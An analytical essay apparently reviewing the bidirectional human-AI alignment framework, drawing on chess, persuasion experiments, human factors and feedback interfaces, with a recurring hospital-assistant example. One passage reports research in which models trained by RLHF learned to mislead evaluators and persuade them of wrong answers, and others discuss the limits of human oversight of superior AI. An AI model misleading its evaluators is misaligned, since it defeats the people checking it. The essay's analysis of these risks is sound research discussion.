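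The study was small, and every grandmaster saw the calculations, so we don't know how much they would have improved without seeing the calculations. The later puzzles may also have been easier. Not every lesson worked. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on one concept before the lesson but missed it on a similar puzzle afterwards. Others mentioned the right move in their notes and then rejected it, which Schut and colleagues attributed to the pull of familiar strategies. The researchers had also discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another program, so the results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many.

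This is still good evidence for the human side of the framework, because even some of the best players in the world learned from AlphaZero. But they missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson, so they still could not check its moves unaided.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers could look inside the network, and AlphaZero had not been trained to impress people. The grandmasters could work through its calculations of what would happen after each move and judge the resulting positions. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

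### When the AI is better at arguing

Persuasion is a harder test for human adaptation, because a persuasive AI can affect the judgement people would use to check it. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told which they had. The table compares their change in agreement with that of people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

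| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the average AI.

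Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of closing the gap. One was to coach 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, because exposure to superhuman programs has improved human play in board games. For about eight hours, the debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but gained only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

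In the other attempt, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This result seems to favor changing the AI over changing people, but it doesn't settle the question for supervisors. People were coached to persuade, but listeners received no coaching in how to avoid being persuaded of something false, which is what a supervisor has to do.

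Hackenburg and colleagues found that when more of a persuader's claims were false, listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect dishonesty (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as true ones, and listeners felt they had learned just as much from them. But these were ordinary people in a 14-minute chat, and their job wasn't to look for errors. A professional supervisor with a reference library and more time would probably do better.

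The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later. That is reassuring about people's long-term opinions, though people who talk to an AI every week might not recover in the same way. The fading helps less with supervision, because a supervisor only has to be convinced until she approves the decision.

In these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that a model can learn to mislead people without such an instruction when its training reward is an imperfect measure of correctness. The model learned to exploit its evaluators' weaknesses and convince them of wrong answers. The models in that study are old, but the incentive remains wherever developers reward an AI for seeming right.

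The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which the model earned only for being right. On programming tasks, where the code had to pass every test, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. On question answering, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This reward removed much of the incentive to mislead, but it didn't help people see which answers to the questions were right.

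### Where people can check the answer

A perfect reward is possible only if somebody already knows the answers. Whether people can adapt to a superior AI depends more on how they can find out when it is wrong than on how far it surpasses them.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. A programmer can run tests on code she couldn't have written, and a chess player can check a move by playing on to see who wins. In these cases, the human side of the framework works much as it does with weaker systems, even when the AI is far better than the person. The tests have to be good, since a program can pass them and still fail on a case nobody thought of.

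In other domains, people find out later whether the AI was right. The nurse can't judge the letter about itching today, but a doctor will examine the patient. Suppose she and the assistant disagree about 40 letters in a month and the hospital arranges prompt appointments for all 40. The assistant turns out to be right about 34 and the nurse about 6. She now knows she should usually defer to it, although she still can't explain any single ranking, and she can study the six for a pattern. Adjusting by track record in this way works only while next month's letters resemble this month's and the supplier doesn't replace the assistant, and it doesn't protect the first patients.

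The hardest domains have no agreed answers. No later event will prove how long a justified complaint about a rude receptionist should wait behind a new letter about chest pain. Most of the policy questions in the persuasion experiments are partly like this, and on those questions the better arguer can win without being right. Scalable oversight may help with the factual parts of such questions. For example, debate might expose a false claim about waiting times, but it can't determine what the hospital owes each patient.

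Volume can also move a task from the easy group to the hard one. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. If each claim takes two minutes to check, a listener needs 74 minutes for the first and 24 for the second. She won't check all 37 claims, even though she could check any one of them. Limiting how much an AI can show its supervisor is a modest change that might preserve her ability to supervise it. The experiment didn't test whether listeners caught more errors when the AI wrote less.

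### Co-alignment with a superintelligence

Zeng and colleagues start from the problem that if people can't check what an AI does, they have to depend on its motives. They want to redefine the alignment of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every domain, as "super co-alignment", in which humans and AI work out shared values together. Their plan combines external oversight with intrinsic alignment. For external oversight, automated tools would find and correct misaligned behaviour while humans keep the final decision. Intrinsic alignment would give the AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds and the capacity for empathy, so that it cares about people without being made to.

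Zeng and colleagues model the second part on the evolution of morality in mammals, which they trace from care for offspring to care for mates, kin and larger groups. They want to start while people can still control AI, and they compare the process to raising a child. They also propose principles for people, including respect for an AI's privacy, and expect us to revise our values so that both sides can live in what they call a sustainable symbiotic society.

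Zeng and colleagues' plan goes further than the bidirectional framework, which doesn't call for people to change their values to suit an AI. The plan therefore needs stronger assumptions about the AI.

Zeng and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would want to revise human values. They see "no reasonable logic" for it to keep conventional ones, because it would be both able and willing to improve on them. It could plausibly be able to, but that doesn't mean it would be willing. AlphaZero is far better at chess than the people who built it, and it still pursues the goal they gave it. A more general system might develop goals of its own, but that would depend on how people trained it. Zeng and colleagues also describe the superintelligence they hope for as "fundamentally human-centric", so they must think it could keep at least some of the values we give it.

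Zeng and colleagues also assume that an AI that understands and empathises with others will treat them well. They acknowledge that an AI that understands minds could use this to deceive people, which is one reason they keep the external oversight, but they expect empathy to make it want to behave well. However, people have empathy and still treat strangers badly, and the mammals in their account evolved to care about animals they lived with and depended on. A superintelligence might not depend on us for anything. The supporting experiments, in which AI agents put others' interests before their own, are early, and Zeng and colleagues claim only that they show the beginnings of moral intuition.

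The plan also relies on the AI responding well to our efforts. Zeng and colleagues admit that harmony isn't guaranteed, but they argue that if humans align themselves with the shared values, a superintelligence will have good reasons to live peacefully with us. It might not act on those reasons, however. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. They reply that gorillas can't effectively shape our behaviour, whereas we can still shape the AI's. That is a strong argument for working on AI now, but it gives us little reason to change ourselves. People who protect gorillas do so because of human values, and it would make little difference if the gorillas adopted those values.

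Even if all these assumptions hold, it is unclear what it would mean to shape values together when one side argues much better than the other. Suppose a future AI proposes that hospitals should rank patients by the years of healthy life that treatment would add, and the public agrees after a month of discussion. People may have recognised a better principle, or the AI may have been more persuasive than those who objected. The difficulty Carroll and colleagues raise applies here too, since the public would approve of the change after the discussion but might not have approved of it before. With a less persuasive AI, opponents would at least have a fair chance of winning the argument.

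The two parts of the plan therefore carry different risks. External oversight is useful whether or not a superintelligence turns out to be empathetic. So is research on giving AI better motives, as long as nobody relaxes the oversight because of it. Asking people to revise their values is safe only if the AI's motives are good, and people would need a way to check those motives without relying on the AI's own account of them.

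## Whether the framework adds anything to earlier concepts

In 2024, Shen and colleagues presented aligning humans to AI as a novel concept. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they called it an "underexplored dimension", a more modest claim, since an old idea can also be underexplored. They also claim that alignment continues while people use AI, that HCI and machine learning need a common vocabulary, and that research should change direction as a result. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

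### People were adjusting to machines long before

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines such as aircraft and control rooms. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, reviewed the field's research on trust. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for more than a day before running aground in 1995. Lee and See concluded that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. The framework's category for trust and reliance has the same aim.

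Lee and See also distinguish calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches the system's overall ability, from specificity, which is whether they trust its parts differently and adjust their trust from one occasion to another. Suppose the hospital's assistant ranks 167 of 170 typed letters correctly and 13 of 30 scans. It is right 90% of the time overall, so if the administrator expects 90%, her calibration is perfect. But if she expects 90% on the scans too, she will think it ranked 27 of them correctly when it ranked only 13. The framework's category for "recalibrating" trust doesn't make this distinction.

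On trust and recalibration, Shen and colleagues cite only works from 2019 or later in the 2025 text. One of these is a survey of research on trust in automated systems, so they could easily have found the older literature through it.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came even closer to the framework in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1983), which described a two-sided relationship between operator and machine 41 years earlier. They pointed out that an operator works with a model of the machine, and that the machine contains an image of its operator, because its designers made assumptions about who would use it. They wanted designers to make that image fit the real user.

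In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Hollnagel and Woods treat the person and the machine as one system and examine how well it keeps control of a situation. For the hospital, this means checking whether seriously ill patients get a quick reply before deciding whether the assistant or the administrator should change. Woods also describes a "law of stretched systems": when a tool makes work faster, organisations tend to use the gain to demand more work. An administrator who can now sort the post in an hour may also be given the post from two other hospitals, and lose the time she would have spent checking scans. The framework lists effects on the workplace but contains no prediction this specific.

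However, a supplier can train a language model on its users' choices, whereas an autopilot of the 1990s didn't learn from its pilots. If the administrator accepts the ranking of thirty scans without reading them, the supplier may record thirty approvals. Misplaced trust can then harm the next version of the model as well as the current task. This is a good reason to study trust and training together, which human factors researchers had less need to do.

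### Alignment that continues during use

Shen and colleagues offer surprisingly little evidence for their central complaint that earlier researchers treated alignment as static. In 2024, they cited only Wikipedia's article on AI alignment for it. In 2025, they cite specific work, including Ouyang and colleagues, as examples of the one-way approach. But their main source for the dynamic view is Carroll and colleagues, who are themselves machine-learning researchers.

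Similarly, the 2024 text's section on aligning humans to AI opens with a quotation about AI agents that influence people's actions, intentions and strategies. The quotation comes from *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Hong, Levine and Dragan trained agents to steer people towards better performance on shared tasks. This work and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2016, show that some machine-learning researchers already modelled people who act, learn and change. The complaint is fair about the methods companies mostly use to train language models, but much less fair about the theory.

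Outside machine learning, the nearest precedent is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which proposes evaluating AI in three layers. For the hospital's assistant, a capability test would measure how often it misreads a scan, and a human interaction test would measure how often the administrator notices. A study of systemic impact might find that 100 hospitals have bought the same assistant, and that people who write by hand now wait longer at all of them.

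Shen and colleagues acknowledge the influence of Weidinger's team, whom they quote in support of their own view: "The interaction of technical and social components determines whether risk manifests." But the two schemes have different purposes. Weidinger and colleagues give evaluators a way to find problems that appear only in use, but finding one doesn't show whether to retrain the assistant or the staff. The framework lists possible changes to both the AI and the people who use it, but has no test for which change a given problem needs.

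Hoffmann and Theodorou (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and also concluded that alignment is an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Their definition includes managing the cognitive limits of both sides and balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands that different groups' values create. Including these conflicts improves on the framework's definition, which doesn't mention them. Their review appeared more than a year after the framework, so it isn't a precedent. But they built their account from themes in the papers they reviewed, which suggests that the idea was already spread across the literature and that Shen and colleagues brought it together.

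### What each field does with the same click

The case for a common vocabulary is better supported, because Shen and colleagues compared how the two communities collect human feedback and found three differences.

| | Language processing and machine learning | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Mostly numbers and text, with some feedback inferred from behaviour | Also sketches, gestures, images and location |
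| Moment | Mostly ratings and rankings while building a training set | More varied interactions while a person uses the AI |
| Purpose | To train the model | To understand the person |

Suppose the administrator drags a complaint about parking from third place to 140th. A machine-learning engineer stores 137 comparisons, one for each letter that is now above the complaint but used to be below it. An HCI researcher asks her why she moved it and learns that another department answers letters about parking. The engineer's data, though plentiful, will therefore teach the assistant something false about urgency, while the researcher has the right explanation, but from only one person and with no standard way of getting it into the model.

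Part of the reason for the gap is mathematical. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a comparison into a training signal in one line, and no equally simple formula exists for a sketch or a remark. In the other direction, Shen and colleagues found that HCI researchers don't often study rating and ranking, although language models learn a great deal from both. An HCI researcher who wanted to influence these models could reasonably start with the rating screen.

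Shi has done so, but a table in that paper shows that the gap remains. It compares six interfaces for collecting feedback, including IGC and DxHF. In one, raters see a map of a simulated robot's states, draw a lasso around clusters and type in their order. In another, they choose between two clips with the arrow keys. In DxHF, they can hover over, select and reorder individual claims. Yet all six produce the same kind of training data: choices between two things, either made directly or derived by the system from a ranking or group judgement. Most of what the rater does on screen therefore never reaches the reward model, even when HCI researchers design the interface.

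This comparison of the two fields is probably the most original part of the review, because it required reading both literatures with the same set of labels. However, the chart behind it only matches techniques with example papers, so it shows that the fields differ but doesn't show how much a model would gain from richer feedback.

The framework also does rather little to connect the fields it compares. Shen and colleagues wrote each direction for a different field, so an engineer can read her half and find it sensible without reading the other. The meetings may have done more than the vocabulary to connect the fields. According to the 2026 workshop proposal, more than 250 people have joined an online channel where both communities share papers, though joining a channel doesn't mean that anyone has changed their methods.

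### Whether later papers need the framework

If the framework has redirected research, the papers that cite it should depend on it. A rough test is to remove the framework from each paper and see what else would have to be cut.

Shi's paper on interfaces makes a useful case for better rating screens, and it would make that case equally well without the bidirectional framework. It cites the framework once, alongside an older paper on reward modelling, as a source for the name "human-AI alignment problem". The structure of its argument comes from models of information visualisation, which describe how data become pictures that a person can explore, and its aim comes from Terry and colleagues' evaluation alignment.

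The chapter on education depends a little more on the framework, which Shen names as the basis for the whole chapter. The chapter recommends fairness audits, privacy laws, certification before schools buy a product, and clear rules on who answers for errors. These recommendations could all stand without the framework. The chapter also lists value sensitive design as one technical strategy among several. It would lose a norm called "reciprocal learning", under which teachers and students learn to critique and guide a system as it adapts to them.

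The chapter's account of AI as a support tool, then a partner, then a tutor also resembles the framework's three roles for AI. The roles are helpful because a program that marks multiple-choice tests places much lighter demands on a teacher than one that talks with pupils at length. But Shen presents them as a historical progression, and researchers were already building computer tutors in the 1970s, so a list of roles works better here than a timeline.

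*Rationalize* makes the most use of the framework. Dasgupta and colleagues describe four pairs of roles for an analyst and an AI, and for each pair they work out what the AI has to adapt to and what the person has to learn:

- **Explorer and Guide.** The AI learns whether the analyst is interested in trends or oddities, and she learns what it tends to show her and what it leaves out.
- **Investigator and Informant.** The AI explains itself in a way that meets her standards of evidence, and she learns when its conclusions are unreliable.
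- **Teacher and Student.** The AI takes in her corrections, and she sees what they changed.
- **Judge and Advocate.** The AI works with suitable priorities among values, and she treats its case as one input to her decision.

The roles for people come from earlier work on visual analytics, and the headings for reasoning come from a textbook approach to critical thinking. The framework adds the rule that every pair needs an entry for both the human and the AI side. A designer thinking only about aligning the AI might just give the administrator a box for corrections, while one who also had to fill in the human side would show her that her correction moved forty other letters. Showing the consequences of the user's actions is already one of the 2019 guidelines, so the framework is a good checklist here rather than a new idea.

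This sample is also skewed towards people with ties to the framework. Both workshop papers went to a meeting on bidirectional alignment that the framework's lead author helped to organise, and she wrote the education chapter herself, so these researchers had an obvious reason to mention the framework. It would be much stronger evidence that research has changed direction if researchers with no such ties had run a different experiment because of it.

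### What the wider word costs

A few searches for peer reviews of the NeurIPS paper and for critical articles found no criticism that names the framework, but they were too limited to show that none exists. The closest thing to a reply to the objection about novelty is the limitations section in both versions, where Shen and colleagues write that the framework can "naturally extend" beyond computing to cognitive science, psychology and the social study of technology. This doesn't answer the objection, because human factors researchers were already working in this area before the framework.

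The most serious objection seems to be about the word "alignment", which used to describe whether an AI does what people intend. Suppose the hospital's supplier announces that it has doubled its spending on alignment. A buyer who knows the older meaning will assume that the supplier has improved the assistant. Under the wider meaning, the supplier may have spent the money on training videos for administrators. The videos may be worth having, but a buyer or regulator would want to know that the money went to them.

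The wider meaning also makes it harder to answer simple questions, such as whether a particular assistant is aligned. An assistant might misread handwriting while the administrator using it, who knows this, reads the scans herself. Together they produce the ranking that the hospital intended, so in one sense the assistant is aligned. If she leaves, the patients are at risk again, although the software has not changed. It would be clearer to say that the assistant has a fault and the administrator compensates for it.

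Some philosophers already use similar language for something bad. *The message hidden within the pattern a reverse alignment problem* (2026) is about alignment in the reverse direction, reached "by making humans more 'machine-like'". It examines this through value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for people replacing their own rich values with a simplified version, often a number, that an institution gives them. The administrator who began to count closed letters is an example. Shen and colleagues' 2025 definition excludes her case, but someone who reads the phrase before the definition could reasonably think it describes her.

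On the other hand, the word "alignment" attracts researchers from other fields. A machine-learning researcher who doesn't read human factors journals may go to a workshop on alignment, and the one at ICLR drew many submissions for a new topic. The framework's own labels would also remove most of the ambiguity if people used them. A supplier could, for example, report separately how much it spent on aligning AI to humans and on aligning humans to AI. But people tend to drop such qualifiers, and then the ambiguity returns.

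### Forward and backward alignment

Readers can also confuse the two directions with forward and backward alignment, a division made in *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. Forward alignment means training a system to be aligned. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about whether it is, which the survey calls assurance, and governing it accordingly. The two form a cycle, because evaluators' findings in one round shape the training in the next.

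Both halves of this division are mainly about the AI, so backward alignment isn't the same as aligning humans to AI. The two schemes classify the same work differently.

| At the hospital | Forward or backward | Direction in the bidirectional framework |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the assistant on nurses' rankings | Forward | AI to humans |
| The supplier scores the new version on last year's letters | Backward, as assurance | AI to humans |
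| An auditor checks the installed assistant for bias | Backward, as assurance | Humans to AI |
| Parliament makes suppliers liable for faults they knew about | Backward, as governance | Humans to AI |
| The administrator learns that the assistant misreads handwriting | Neither | Humans to AI |

The last row shows what the framework covers and the division in Ji and colleagues' survey leaves out. The rows above it suggest that the survey's division is easier to apply, because it depends on whether somebody is changing the system or checking and governing it. The framework, by contrast, assigns two similar checks, the supplier's and the auditor's, to opposite directions.

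Shi adds to the confusion by using "forward path" for the route from the AI to the person, meaning how an interface presents the AI's output, and "feedback loop" for the route back. In Ji and colleagues' scheme, the person's feedback belongs to forward alignment. Anyone who uses "forward" in this area should explain which direction they mean.

### A measure, a prediction or a design

The framework would add more than a good arrangement of existing work if it led to a measure, prediction or design that neither human factors nor machine learning provides.

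Human-factors researchers can score how well the administrator predicts the assistant's mistakes, and machine-learning researchers can score how well a model predicts her choices. Both scores could rise for the bad reason that she has adopted the assistant's way of ranking. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest tracking how often an analyst and an AI use the same sources and how often their inferences conflict, but a mistake that both have come to share would also count as success on those measures.

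A better measure would include her judgement without the assistant. Every six months, the hospital could ask her to rank the same fifty old letters unaided, and have nurses who don't use the assistant review any changes in her rankings. If she predicts the assistant better and her own rankings haven't changed, or have changed in ways the nurses endorse, she understands it better. If her rankings have drifted towards the assistant's and the nurses can't see why, her agreement with it is worth much less.

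The framework also contains the beginnings of a prediction. Shen and colleagues describe the two directions as "interconnected", and if that is more than a figure of speech, working on both should have an effect that working on each separately doesn't. A hospital group could test this in four sets of wards. These results are invented:

| | Letters ranked correctly, of 200 |
|---|---|
| No change | 150 |
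| The assistant flags doubtful scans | 154 |
| Staff take a course on the assistant's faults | 158 |
| Both | 176 |

The flags add 4 letters and the course adds 8, so together they would give 162 if their effects were independent. The other 14 letters come from the combination, perhaps because staff ignore the flags until the course explains them. If this extra effect were usually close to zero, the two fields could keep working separately and lose nothing. Bansal and colleagues' work on updates shows one way the two sides interact, since a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse when its user hasn't adjusted. Nobody has derived a rule from the framework for predicting when the interaction will be large and whether it will help or hurt.

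Li and Song's BiCA has an unusual design that limits how far training may move the human side. But the human in their tests is a program, and the limit applies to good and bad changes alike. A simpler design would use the difference between the two fields' feedback. Each morning, the assistant could hide its ranking of ten letters until the administrator had ranked them herself and given a short reason for each. The supplier would get training data that the assistant's ranking had not influenced that morning, and the administrator would see where she and the assistant disagree while the letters were still on her desk.
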